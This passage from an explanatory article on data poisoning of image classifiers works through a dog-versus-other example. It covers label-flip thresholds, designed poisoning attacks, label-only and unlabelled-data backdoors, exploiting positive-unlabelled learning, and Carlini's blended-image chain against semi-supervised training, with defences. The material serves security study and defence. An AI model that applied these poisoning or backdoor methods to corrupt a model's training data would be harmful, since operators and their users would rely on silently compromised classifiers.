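Even the final collapse happens only because the threshold is 1/2. With 5,000 mislabelled dogs, the ideal classifier gives the most obvious dogs a probability of being a dog just under 1/2, and the most obvious non-dogs a probability near 0. Lowering the threshold to 1/3 would restore the full 93.3% accuracy.

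If the two classes are easier to tell apart, the curve stays flat for longer but drops at the same point. Moving the means out to ±2.23 gives an error of 1.3% on clean data, the same as a linear classifier's on Dogfish. Balanced accuracy is then 95.5% after adding 4,900 mislabelled dogs and falls to 50% after adding another 100.

Collapse occurs at a lower poison share if the attacker relabels existing dog images instead of adding new ones, because each flip removes a correct label as well as adding a wrong one. The required ratio after k flips is 5,000 / (5,000 − 2k), so 2,500 flips are enough, a poison share of 25%. The share is also lower if dog images are rare. In a training set of 1,000 dogs and 9,000 others, adding 1,000 dogs labelled "other" cancels out all the correct dog labels, and the poison share is only 9%.

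### Errors in both directions

When errors are equally frequent in both directions, the formula predicts no loss until half the labels are wrong, beyond which the classifier should learn to swap the two classes. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Label Noise* on a toy problem similar to the one above, with two normally distributed clouds of 200 points each. They flipped labels at random, trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability) and averaged the results of five trials.

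| Labels flipped | 0% | 20% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.1% | 91.9% | 89.2% | 83.3% | 65.1% | 20.4% | 11.7% |

Accuracy drops where the theory predicts, but the drop begins a little early because the model has only 400 training points. When 45% of labels are wrong, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 55 to 45, and chance can reverse that majority in a small sample. Accuracy was 92.6% in one trial with 45% wrong labels and 59.8% in another.

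Zhu and colleagues also work out how much more data would make up for this. They define relative signal strength as the noisy fraction's distance from 1/2 divided by q's distance from 1/2, which equals 1 − 2a when errors are equally likely in both directions. In their bound, the extra error due to limited data is proportional to 1 / ((1 − 2a)√n), where n is the number of training images. To keep the same bound as with clean labels, an operator needs 1 / (1 − 2a)² times as many images, which is 25 times as many when 40% of labels are wrong and 100 times as many at 45%. Extra data doesn't help in the same way against one-way mislabelling, because the wrong labels change the ideal classifier that training approaches as data is added.

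### Why experiments with ten classes look so reassuring

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known evidence that wrong labels are harmless. The researchers trained networks on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. For each correctly labelled image, they added up to 100 more with random labels. With 100 added per correct one, a small convolutional network still classified 91% of test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, a larger network reached 85% with ten randomly labelled images per correctly labelled one.

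The true label was still the most common one in these experiments. If images of a 7 have one correct label and 100 labels drawn at random from the ten digits, about 11 of the 101 labels are "7" and about 10 are each of the other digits. Each training step averages the updates from many images, so the effects of the random labels roughly cancel and the small surplus of correct labels remains.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favour particular wrong digits. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, accuracy stayed close to its level with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong digit was nearly as frequent as the right one, and then it fell. The same condition applies in the dog example, where the classifier fails once dogs are labelled "other" as often as "dog".

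A dog-versus-other classifier could in principle also tolerate 100 images with coin-toss labels for every clean one, because on average 51 of every 101 labels would be right. But an attacker could eliminate that majority among the dog images by adding just one dog labelled "other" for each clean dog, since these labels are all wrong in the same way and don't cancel out as random ones do.

Experiments with many classes make a given share of wrong labels look safer than it is with two classes. If 40% of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong and the errors are evenly spread, 60% of the images in each class keep the true label and each wrong label gets about 4.4%. With two classes, the same error rate splits the labels 60% to 40%. Zhu and colleagues prove that evenly spread errors don't harm the ideal classifier until their share reaches (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. This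 limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) puts it at 99.9% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

Tolerating more wrong labels also requires more clean data. In the MNIST experiments, reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correctly labelled images when there were ten randomly labelled images for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of clean images fixed as they added noise, and found that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining wrong ones. They also picked the best of several training speeds for each noise level, which an operator can do only with a trusted test set.

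The damage also depends on what the mislabelled pictures show. On CIFAR-10, mislabelled pictures from a different collection did about half as much damage as mislabelled pictures from CIFAR-10 itself, and pictures of pure static did none. For a dog classifier, this suggests that unrelated pictures labelled "dog" would do less harm than the same number of pictures of ordinary dogs labelled "other".

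### Simple classifiers can lose accuracy much earlier

This theory describes an ideal classifier, and real ones can do much worse. Khan and Abusaqer trained three types of classifier on 8,000 MNIST images. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on 2,000 clean test images after random label flips in training, alongside the backdoor results at the same poison share.

| | Clean | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 20% backdoor |
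|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 87.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% | 89.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 79.1% | 82.9% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

With 20% of labels flipped, 80% of the images of each digit still have the right label and only about 2% have any particular wrong one, so an ideal classifier would lose no accuracy. Logistic regression lost 7 points because it has a weight for every pixel and class but only 8,000 training images, so it can fit some of the wrong labels. A random forest takes a vote among decision trees, in this case 100, each trained on a different random sample of the images. It lost less than 1 point, probably because each tree makes errors near different mislabelled images and the other trees outvote it. Voting would not help in the same way against one-way mislabelling, since all the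 trees would be biased towards "other".

The pattern was similar on small images of clothing. The support vector machine lost 6.6 points of accuracy with 10% of labels flipped and 6.0 points with 20% flipped, while the random forest lost at most 0.7 points. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so differences of half a point could be due to chance.

The backdoor images reduce accuracy much less because they all share the white square, so the model can fit them by changing the weights of a few pixels that are blank in normal digits. Randomly mislabelled images share no such feature, so the model can fit them only by distorting weights it uses for the other images. A model that resists label flips can still be vulnerable to a backdoor. The random forest was the most accurate model on clean data and the least affected by label flips, yet the backdoor worked on every test digit stamped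 with the square.

### Pretrained vision models

Operators now usually freeze a pretrained network and train only its last layer, as Koh and Liang did for the Dogfish dataset. Wrong labels can still make that layer less accurate.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, measured this loss of accuracy using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a frozen network, EfficientNet-B0, which turns each image into 1,280 features. With the default settings of a common software library, accuracy fell from 88.8% with clean labels to 68.3% with 20% random label errors and 49.0% with 40%.

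To find out why, Wang and Zhang ranked directions in the feature space by how much the features varied along them. The first 40 directions contained 98.7% of the measured difference between the classes' averages. The other 1,240 barely helped tell the classes apart, but they let the last layer fit wrong labels. Limiting the last layer to about 60 directions raised accuracy from 49.0% to 85.0% with 40% of labels wrong. A stronger penalty on large weights, a standard setting they tuned on 1,000 clean pictures, did slightly better, at 85.9%. Networks with 512 features lost less accuracy under the default settings. ResNet-18, for example, fell from 82.6% to 64.0% with 40% of labels wrong.

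With plenty of data and a tuned last layer, wrong labels can reduce accuracy very little. Zhu and colleagues used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and features from DINOv2, a large network trained without labels. Accuracy was 99.3% with clean labels, 99.1% with half the labels wrong, and 95.5% with 80% wrong. At 90% wrong labels, the theoretical limit for ten classes, it dropped to 10.1%. They tuned the settings on the noisy labels, so an operator with no clean data can do the same.

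Training the whole network instead of only the last layer removes much of this protection. Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, about 40% of which were wrong. With a small version of DINOv2, training only the last layer gave 91.1% accuracy, and training the whole network gave 67.4%. On clean labels, training the whole network was better, at 98.2% against 96.1%. A network can memorise individual wrong labels when all its weights are trained, and a later section describes how this happens during a training run.

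Model size does not reliably predict robustness to wrong labels. In *Balancing Accuracy, Calibration, and Efficiency in Active Learning with Vision Transformers*, Mots'oehli, Mogale and Baek (2025) fine-tuned seven networks on randomly mislabelled pictures. A large model that cuts each picture into patches of 32 by 32 pixels was more robust than smaller models of the same design. But an equally large model with 16-pixel patches did consistently worse than the 32-pixel one and took more than twice as long to train.

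### When the errors follow a pattern

Human labelling errors reduced accuracy more than random ones in Zhu and colleagues' tests. With the full-size DINOv2 features and about 40% of labels wrong, accuracy was 99.1% with random errors and 95.7% with human ones. People confuse things that look alike, so their mistakes are concentrated on certain images. Zhu and colleagues estimate that for at most 4% of the images, the most common label is wrong.

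Two studies from 2026 compare random label errors with patterned ones, which go to particular classes. *Beyond Small-Loss* (Li and Wang, 2026) trained a small two-layer classifier on frozen DINOv2 features of medical images. Its patterned errors gave an image the label of a class that doctors might confuse with the true one. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision–Language Models* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, on photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs. It kept the network frozen and trained only a short string of numbers placed in front of each breed's name, a method known as prompt tuning. Its patterned errors gave each breed's mislabelled images the label of one partner breed.

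| Images | Clean | 40% random errors | 40% patterned errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (balanced accuracy) | 98.5% | 89.4% | 82.3% |
| Skin lesions (balanced accuracy) | 68.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| Cat and dog breeds (accuracy) | not given | 89.2% | 60.8% |

The skin lesions are the exception, possibly because their classes are so unequal. The largest has 12,875 images and the smallest 239. If 40% of labels change at random, the smallest class keeps about 143 correct images and receives about 740 wrong ones from the largest class alone. Patterned errors can add far fewer wrong images to a small class. An operator whose training set has few dogs should expect a similar problem if random errors run in both directions, because even a low error rate among the "other" images can fill the "dog" folder with things that aren't dogs.

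The breed results are the closest to the dog-versus-other case, where there are only two classes, because each breed's patterned errors also go to a single wrong class. With 40% of labels moved to a partner breed, the true breed still led by 60 to 40, so an ideal classifier would have lost no accuracy, but prompt tuning got only 60.8% right. Li, Qi and colleagues explain that CLIP already recognises most breeds, and that wrong labels have the strongest effect on a model that confidently predicts a different class. CLIP scored 88.2% without any training on these labels, and training on them lowered its accuracy to 83.2% even when only 20% had been moved to the partner breed.

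## How much more harm does an attacker do by choosing the images?

An attacker who chooses or designs the poisoned images can do far more harm than one who mislabels images at random. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 after adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data, or 2.9% of the combined training set. Ordinary images with wrong labels lowered its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while images designed to reduce accuracy lowered it by 5.5. A stronger attack by Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, lowered accuracy by 13.7 points. Most of the experiments below use the same amount of poison.

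### Which images matter most

The example from the previous section has 5,000 dogs and 5,000 other images, each scored for how dog-like it is, and an ideal classifier that follows the majority label at each score. Random mislabelling wastes effort here because most dogs picked at random are obvious dogs, and mislabelled copies of them don't change the classifier's answers as long as correct labels remain the majority at those scores.

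An attacker who knows the scores can add mislabelled dogs only where they tip the majority, starting at the threshold of 0, where dogs and other images are equally common. At a score of 0.23 dogs are twice as common, so one mislabelled dog for every two correctly labelled ones is enough. To move the threshold from 0 to s, the attacker needs

5,000 × (fraction of dogs scoring between 0 and s − fraction of others scoring between 0 and s)

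images. The table compares this with the number of randomly picked dogs that does the same damage.

| Balanced accuracy falls from 93.3% to | Dogs picked at random (poison share) | Dogs picked by score (poison share) |
|---|---|---|
| 92.8% | 2,500 (20.0%) | 52 (0.5%) |
| 90.6% | 4,000 (28.6%) | 275 (2.7%) |
| 78.8% | 4,900 (32.9%) | 1,460 (12.7%) |
| 50.0% | 5,000 (33.3%) | 4,330 (30.2%) |

Choosing the images helps an attacker most when the damage is small. It makes almost no difference when the attacker wants the classifier never to answer "dog", because the attacker then has to outvote the correct labels almost everywhere.

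An attacker's choice of images can do only limited harm to an ideal classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors on the clean and poisoned data combined. It makes extra errors on clean images only if that avoids at least as many on poisoned ones. Poisoned images equal in number to 3% of the clean ones can therefore raise its error rate on clean images by at most 3 percentage points.

Real classifiers can lose much more than that because they minimise a loss instead of counting errors, and they use the same weights for every image. A linear support vector machine, for example, uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m is the score in favour of the image's label. If m is above 1, the loss is zero and deleting the image would not change the weights. The boundary's position depends on the images close to it and on those on the wrong side.

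The loss for an image on the wrong side of the boundary grows with its distance from the boundary. An image with m = −9 has a loss of 10, as much as ten images lying exactly on the boundary. Training shifts the boundary to reduce that loss, which also changes the classifier's answers for images that look nothing like the poison. An attacker can therefore do the most harm with images far on the wrong side, which shift the boundary strongly, and the harm is greatest if many clean images lie close to the boundary.

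### The attacker's problem

Researchers write the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another:

choose P to maximise E(w\*), where w\* = the weights w that minimise L(C + P, w).

C is the clean training set, P is the set of poison images, and L is the training loss. E measures how badly the finished model does on test images, or on a stand-in set if the attacker can't see the real ones. The number of images in P is limited. The attacker chooses P first, knowing that the operator will train on whatever is in the data.

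This is hard to solve because judging even one choice of P exactly requires training a model on it. There are more than 10^100 ways to pick 54 of Dogfish's 1,800 training labels to flip, so trying them all is impossible. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler aim, changing the answer for one test image. They proved that deciding whether this can be done with fewer than a given number of label flips is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known method is fast in every case. Particular cases can still be easy. For one handwritten 0, their program found that changing two training labels, out of thousands, was enough to make a linear classifier classify it as a 4.

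Attackers who can alter the images usually settle for a good solution instead of the best one. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the usual approach, in which the attacker trains a model on the current poison, uses it to improve the poison, and repeats. The difficult part is calculating how a small change to one poisoned image would change the trained weights. There is a formula for a linear classifier, because its loss has a single lowest point, but for a deep network the attacker has to approximate the effect of a long training run.

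The idea began with attacks on support vector machines. In 2012, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert studied which labels an attacker should flip, and Biggio, Nelson and Laskov changed the images as well. According to *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), the Biggio attack flips the labels of some samples and then perturbs those samples to maximise the victim's test error. Lu and colleagues report that it was originally tested on only 100 training images of the digits 1 and 7. When they repeated the attack on larger training sets, with the poison fixed at 3% of the clean data, it did less damage.

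### Dogfish and handwritten digits

Researchers still understand these attacks best on linear classifiers. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues tested four of the strongest attacks and found that all four did similar damage on any given dataset, but that the damage varied greatly between datasets. The best attack raised a support vector machine's error from 0.8% to 8.7% on Dogfish, and from 1.2% to 3.6% on the digits 1 and 7.

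They explain the difference with three quantities, all measured along the direction that the clean classifier uses to tell the classes apart. Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, and spread is the standard deviation of scores within a class. Room is the range of scores that a poisoned point can have under the experiment's rules. The table restates their results for five datasets.

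| Dataset | Error on clean data | Increase from poison (points) | Separation / spread | Room / separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.9 | about 4 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.3 | about 4 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.4 | about 7 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.1 | about 20 |
| Enron (spam email) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.2 | about 100 |

Dogs and fish are further apart, relative to their spread, than the digits 4 and 9, but an attacker has almost three times as much room to place a poisoned point on Dogfish. This extra room probably explains why poisoning does slightly more harm there.

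A classifier with low error on clean data can still be vulnerable to poisoning. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails nearest the decision boundary, the error without poisoning fell to 0.2%, but poisoning still raised the error by 33.1 percentage points.

Two experiments on the digits 1 and 7 support the explanation. In the first, the researchers let poisoned images have pixel values up to ten times the normal maximum, which no real image could have. This raised the increase in error from 2.4 to 15.6 points. In the second, they replaced the 3% of images furthest from the boundary with copies of those nearest to it. This raised the increase from 2.4 to 4.4 points, and replacing 30% raised it to 8.1. The second experiment also changed the ratio of separation to room, so it does not isolate one cause, and the researchers claim only a correlation for their results as a whole.

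For linear classifiers that separated trucks from ships, poison also did less damage when the network supplying the features was deeper or had trained for longer. An operator who trains a dog-versus-other classifier on top of a strong pretrained network may therefore get some protection without extra work. But "other" is a much more varied class than ships, fish or the digit 7, so its spread is likely to be larger, and the figures for digits can't be assumed to apply.

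### How far to trust the Dogfish figure

Suya and colleagues followed earlier studies in letting the attacker see the test images as well as the training images. On the Dogfish dataset, this access made the attacks look stronger than they were. With poison equal to 0.1% of the clean data, or about two images, error on the test images rose from 0.8% to 9.5%, while error on the clean training images rose only from 0.1% to 0.8%. With 3% poison, test error was 31.8% and clean training error was 6.5%.

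The attack had overfitted to those 600 test images, so Suya and colleagues considered errors on both the training and test images when reporting the Dogfish result. The error on new photographs of dogs and fish probably lies between the two figures, because the classifier does better on images it trained on and the attack was fitted to the test images. A real attacker, who can't see the operator's trusted test set, should expect much less than 31.8%.

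The poison in these Dogfish attacks also need not correspond to any photograph. The classifier works on lists of 2,048 features, and the attacker writes such a list directly. Each feature only has to stay between the lowest and highest values found in the real data, so a list could combine values that no picture produces together. Someone who uploads photographs to a website has to find pixels that give the desired features, and may not get close. Koh and Liang's attacks on single Dogfish images, described earlier, did alter real pixels, but they were meant to change particular answers, not to lower accuracy in general.

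### Deep networks trained from scratch

When the operator trains every layer, the attacker has to predict both how the features will change and where the final boundary will be. Older methods had little success. Lu and colleagues ran a 2017 method on the full set of MNIST digits, and it took 2,153 hours to produce poison that lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. Their own method, which trains a second network to produce all the poisoned images together, took 75 hours and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points.

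The images from this method keep their correct labels, and those designed against neural networks look much like the originals, so a person checking the labels would probably find nothing wrong. The table shows how much each kind of poison reduced accuracy at a share of 2.9%.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Wrong labels only | 2022 attack | 2023 attack | 2023 attack, pixels kept in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
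| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.4% | 1.5 | 2.8 | 23.0 | 11.3 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.0% | 0.05 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.1% | 0.01 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 0.2 | 5.5 | 13.7 | not given |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.7% | not given | 4.4 | 13.2 | not given |

In the 2023 attack, Lu and colleagues first damage a trained model's weights directly, which someone who can only supply data could not do. They take this bad model as their target and design poisoned images whose effects on the weights during training cancel those of the clean images at exactly that point. If the effects add up to zero, training does not move the weights away from the bad model.

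The last column is the fairest guide to what an attacker could do with image files. Without a limit, the method can give pixels values outside the range of the clean images, but an ordinary image file can only store values from 0 to 255. Keeping the pixels in range reduced the damage on MNIST by roughly 40 to 50%. The CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet figures appear to come from the version without this limit, so they may also be too high for real photographs.

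On the same digits, both neural networks lost much less accuracy than logistic regression. One likely reason is that logistic regression uses a single weighted sum per class, so anything that shifts that sum affects every image. A network is flexible enough to fit some poisoned images without changing its other predictions. The attacker also can't predict the effect of the poisoned images as reliably, because training a network can produce many different sets of weights.

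There is a further obstacle that no amount of computing removes. In a linear classifier with two classes, a bad model gets many clean images wrong, and these pull its weights towards zero. The poison has to pull outwards to hold the weights in place. The outward pull of one poisoned image is

t × (1 − p),

where t is the bad model's score in favour of the image's label and p is the probability that corresponds to that score. As t grows, 1 − p shrinks, and the product never exceeds 0.28, however extreme the image is. If the clean images pull inwards with an average strength of c, the attacker needs at least c / 0.28 poisoned images for every clean one.

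For the bad version of ResNet-18 that Lu and colleagues chose as a target, this formula gives 1.29 poisoned images per clean image, a poison share of 56%. The minimum they can prove for ten classes is about a quarter as many images, but they found the two-class formula a better guide in practice. An attacker needs to reach the threshold only to reproduce that particular model, and can do a lot of harm with fewer images. The target model was 21.7 points less accurate than the clean one. A poison share of 2.9% lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, and raising the share to 50% increased the loss to only 18.3 points. With random one-way mislabelling, by contrast, accuracy falls little at low shares and collapses near the highest ones.

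The attacker in these experiments also has the clean training data and knows which kind of model the operator will train. Knowing the kind of model can make a large difference. In the 2022 experiments, images designed against logistic regression lowered that model's accuracy by 2.8 points but the convolutional network's by only 0.3. But images designed against the convolutional network worked on all three MNIST models.

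Computing time also remains a limit. The 2022 attack on ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight graphics processors, for a training set of 35,000 tiny pictures. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026), which proposes a method for solving such nested problems, still tests poisoning on MNIST and on a small CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional layers. Koh and colleagues designed some attacks on linear classifiers to get past data filters too. A later section covers how well filters work.

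### Harm that barely shows in accuracy

An attacker who cares about only one kind of image can relabel a few training examples, without designing pixels or spending months on computing. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) gives an example from a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. Relabelling 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the training set) as "car" made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6% both before and after the relabelling.

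Overall accuracy barely reflects such errors when the affected class is rare, as in the earlier example of missed dogs. Trucks were about 3% of the data, so misclassifying every truck could lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 points, and normal variation between training runs can hide a drop of that size.

Attackers normally plant a backdoor by putting a chosen mark on some training images, but they can also do it by changing only the labels. An operator who supplies all the images and pays others only to label them is therefore still at risk. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed this in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*. They first trained a model with an ordinary backdoor, then searched for wrong labels that would steer training on unmarked images in the same direction. After they changed 1,000 labels in CIFAR-10, 2% of the total, the model trained on them gave the attacker's chosen answer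 for 99.4% of marked test images, while its accuracy on unmarked ones fell by only 1.8 points.

Jha and colleagues considered an attack by a group of paid labellers working together. The attack was weaker but still worked when the attacker did not know the exact model or have all the training data. Their tests used datasets with ten or more classes, so it is unknown how many labels the attack would take with only "dog" and "other". An operator looking for this backdoor would not find its mark on any training image or in a trusted test set of ordinary photographs.

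## What can images without labels do?

In ordinary training, an unlabelled image has no effect on the weights, because the loss is calculated by comparing the model's score with a label. The image matters only if the operator uses it in some other way. Many operators file every picture that nobody marked as a dog under "other". Some let the model guess the missing labels and train on these guesses, called pseudo-labels. Others train the network's features on unlabelled pictures before using any labels. An attacker who can upload pictures but not label them can exploit all of these practices, though each requires different pictures.

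### When unmarked means "other"

When people record only positive examples, a standard technique is to treat the unmarked ones as negatives. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) gives the example of social networks, where users can "like" a product but have no way to mark the opposite. Similarly, users of a photo service might tag dogs but never tag pictures as "not a dog". If untagged pictures are then treated as negatives, every untagged picture of a dog is mislabelled.

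Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out how this changes the classifier's score. They were looking for proteins missing from a specialised database, which lists the proteins that belong in it but none that don't. Suppose people mark a fraction c of all dogs and pick those dogs at random. An image has a mark only if it shows a dog and somebody marked that dog, so

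chance of a mark = c × chance of being a dog.

A classifier trained to separate marked from unmarked images learns the probability that an image is marked. If people marked 80% of dogs, every score is 0.8 times the true probability that the image shows a dog, so an image needs a true probability of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 to reach a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 corrects this. The label-noise formula for one-way mislabelling gives the same result when a fifth of dogs are labelled "other".

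The operator can estimate c without new labels by using Elkan and Noto's method, which averages the classifier's scores for marked images that were set aside. An unmistakable dog has a probability of 1 of being a dog, so it should score c. In a toy test with 20% of the positives marked (c = 0.2), the average over 20 marked examples was 0.193. Ambiguous dogs score less than c, so the estimate tends to be a little low.

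An operator who knows c can also estimate how many dogs are among the unmarked images. If users marked 160 dogs and c is 0.8, there are about 160 / 0.8 = 200 dogs in total, 40 of them in the "other" folder. This works only if the marked and unmarked images come from the same collection. An operator who gets dogs from a kennel club and everything else from a web scrape can't tell from these data how many dogs the scrape contains.

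Elkan and Noto also offer a correction during training, in which each unmarked image appears twice, once as a dog and once as "other", with weights that add up to 1. With c = 0.8, an unmarked image that scores 0.4 gets a weight of 1/6 as a dog and 5/6 as "other".

All of this depends on the marked dogs being a random sample, which an attacker can prevent. Suppose a training set has 1,000 dogs, 100 of them huskies, and users marked 80% of each breed. An attacker uploads 220 unlabelled huskies. Now only 80 of 320 huskies are marked, so a typical husky scores 0.25 while other dogs still score 0.8. The average score of the marked dogs is about 0.75, which puts the corrected threshold at 0.37. The classifier finds the other breeds but misses the huskies, even though the operator applied the correction properly.

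*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* covers the case where the marked examples are a biased sample. According to its abstract, existing methods either have to estimate each positive example's chance of being labelled or make overly restrictive assumptions about how people label. An operator who suspects this kind of attack could instead have someone label a random sample of the unmarked pictures.

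### How a model labels its own training images

Pseudo-labelling doesn't assume that an unmarked picture is "other". A widely used version is FixMatch, which Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, tested on CIFAR-10. It reached 94.9% accuracy with only 250 labelled images and 88.6% with 40. The training program repeats these steps:

1. It takes 64 labelled images and computes their loss in the usual way.
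2. It takes 448 unlabelled images, flips or shifts each one slightly, and records the model's guess.
3. It ignores every guess to which the model gives a probability below 0.95.
4. It distorts the remaining images heavily, for example by blanking out a patch, and computes a loss that is large if the model's answer no longer matches its guess.
5. It adjusts the weights to lower both losses, then goes on to the next images.

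Early in training, few guesses reach 0.95. As the model becomes more confident, it trains on more of the unlabelled images.

A wrong guess that passes the threshold can lead to others. Suppose the labelled "other" images include some sheep, and the model gives an unlabelled white poodle a 0.96 probability of being "other". It gives the heavily distorted copy only 0.60, so the poodle changes the weights with a strength of 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. This change also raises the "other" score of similar pictures. A second poodle moves from 0.94 to 0.96, passes the threshold and begins to raise the score of a third. *Semi-supervised learning for marine anomaly detection on board satellites* (2025) describes this problem by its usual name, confirmation bias, in which the network overfits to its own wrong pseudo-labels and its later guesses get worse.

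The threshold gives limited protection because it filters only by confidence, and the model can assign high confidence to a wrong label. Labelled poodles would counteract these errors, but the 40 labelled images may not include any. If the operator keeps the pseudo-labels for the next retraining round, the errors carry over.

Under the default rule, which treats unlabelled images as "other", a thousand ordinary dog pictures without labels become a thousand mislabelled images. A model that predicts the missing labels will probably label most of them "dog", and training on them may even improve it. To harm this model, an attacker has to find or make pictures that it labels wrongly.

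### A chain of in-between images

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, found a way to make unlabelled images that cause a chosen misclassification. Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to label one particular dog photo "other". Uploading only that photo without a label doesn't work, because it resembles other dog photos and the model classifies it as "dog". Instead, the attacker picks an image that the operator has labelled "other", such as a photo of a lorry, and uploads a series of blends of the two photos. The first blend is nearly all lorry, each later one contains slightly more of the dog photo, and the last image is the dog photo itself.

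The model first learns the labelled lorry. The nearest blend looks almost the same, so the model soon guesses "other" for it with high confidence and trains on that guess. This raises the "other" score of the next blend, and the label moves along the chain until it reaches the dog. FixMatch makes the attack easier because it trains the model to give the same answer to slightly different versions of a picture. In one run that Carlini plotted, the model had learned the starting image after about ten epochs, and the wrong label reached the target around epoch 80.

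A chain of 50 images, or 0.1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, was enough for the attack on FixMatch to work in seven of eight attempts, and a chain of 100 worked in all eight. Across three training methods and three image collections, with eight attempts per setting, the attack succeeded in 67% of attempts with 0.1% poison and 91% with 0.5%. Carlini also trained 1,600 models with less data and fewer epochs, and the attack succeeded in 51% of them. Some target images were nearly always easy to attack and others nearly always hard, and Carlini found no explanation for the difference.

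More accurate training methods were more vulnerable. The attack succeeded over 80% of the time against the three newest methods but rarely against four older ones, whose accuracy was at best about 60%. When Carlini deliberately trained the newer methods to a lower accuracy, the attack succeeded less often. Carlini argues that better methods extract more information from unlabelled images, including false information. Using more labelled images sometimes helped. Raising their number from 40 to 4,000 cut the attack's success rate against MixMatch from five in eight to one in eight, but the rate against FixMatch stayed at seven in eight.

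These experiments assume that the attacker knows at least one of the operator's labelled images. Without that knowledge, and with 1% poison, the classifier gave the target the attacker's chosen label in about half of the attempts. It mislabelled the target in every attempt, often as a third class that one of the intermediate blends happened to resemble. A dog-versus-other classifier has no third class, so it is unclear how often the attack would work on one.

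### Finding the chain

Simple blends look like double exposures, and a program can find them by checking for images that lie on a straight line between two others. This check took less than ten minutes on Carlini's datasets. But an attacker can use an image generator to produce more natural in-between pictures, which the check misses. With 1% poison, this version of the attack worked in nine of ten attempts. Grouping images by pixel similarity and deleting the largest group caught the poison in Carlini's attacks, though Carlini expects small shifts or colour changes would defeat this defence.

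A stronger defence tracks how the model's predictions for unlabelled images change during training. The program records each prediction after every epoch, then looks for pairs in which a change in one image's prediction comes one epoch before a similar change in the other's. A clean photo of a dog has many look-alikes, and its prediction doesn't closely follow that of any single one, whereas a poisoned image's prediction follows that of the image before it in the chain. Carlini scored each image by how much its changes differed from those of the five images it followed most closely. In a typical run, clean images averaged 0.02 and every poisoned image scored below 0.0002.

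This separated the poisoned images from the clean ones perfectly wherever the attack had worked. Where the attack had failed, the defence still found every poisoned image but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. The operator has to train twice, once to find the poison and once without it, which doubles the computing time. The clean images closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of each other, and removing such images lowers accuracy only slightly. Carlini expects future attacks to get around this defence as well. The defence is also unlikely to catch unlabelled dogs filed under "other" by default, because they don't get their labels from one another.

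### Backdoors without labels

An attacker can also plant a backdoor with unlabelled images. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) put a faint repeating grid over pictures that already belonged to the class they wanted the model to output. For a classifier that sorts pictures into "dog" and "other", these could be lorries and sofas. The model correctly labels them "other" and then trains on those labels. Since the grid is easier to learn than the shape of a lorry, the model learns that the grid means "other", and it later gives that label to a dog with the same grid over it.

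Poisoning 0.2% of the training data made most of the tested models give the attacker's chosen answer for over 80% of marked test images, while accuracy on unmarked images stayed close to normal. The attacker needed no labelled images and didn't have to know what kind of network the operator used. The mark is a grid that has to cover the whole picture, because the heavy distortions used in training would often cut out a small sticker in one corner. Earlier backdoor attacks failed under the same conditions, partly for this reason.

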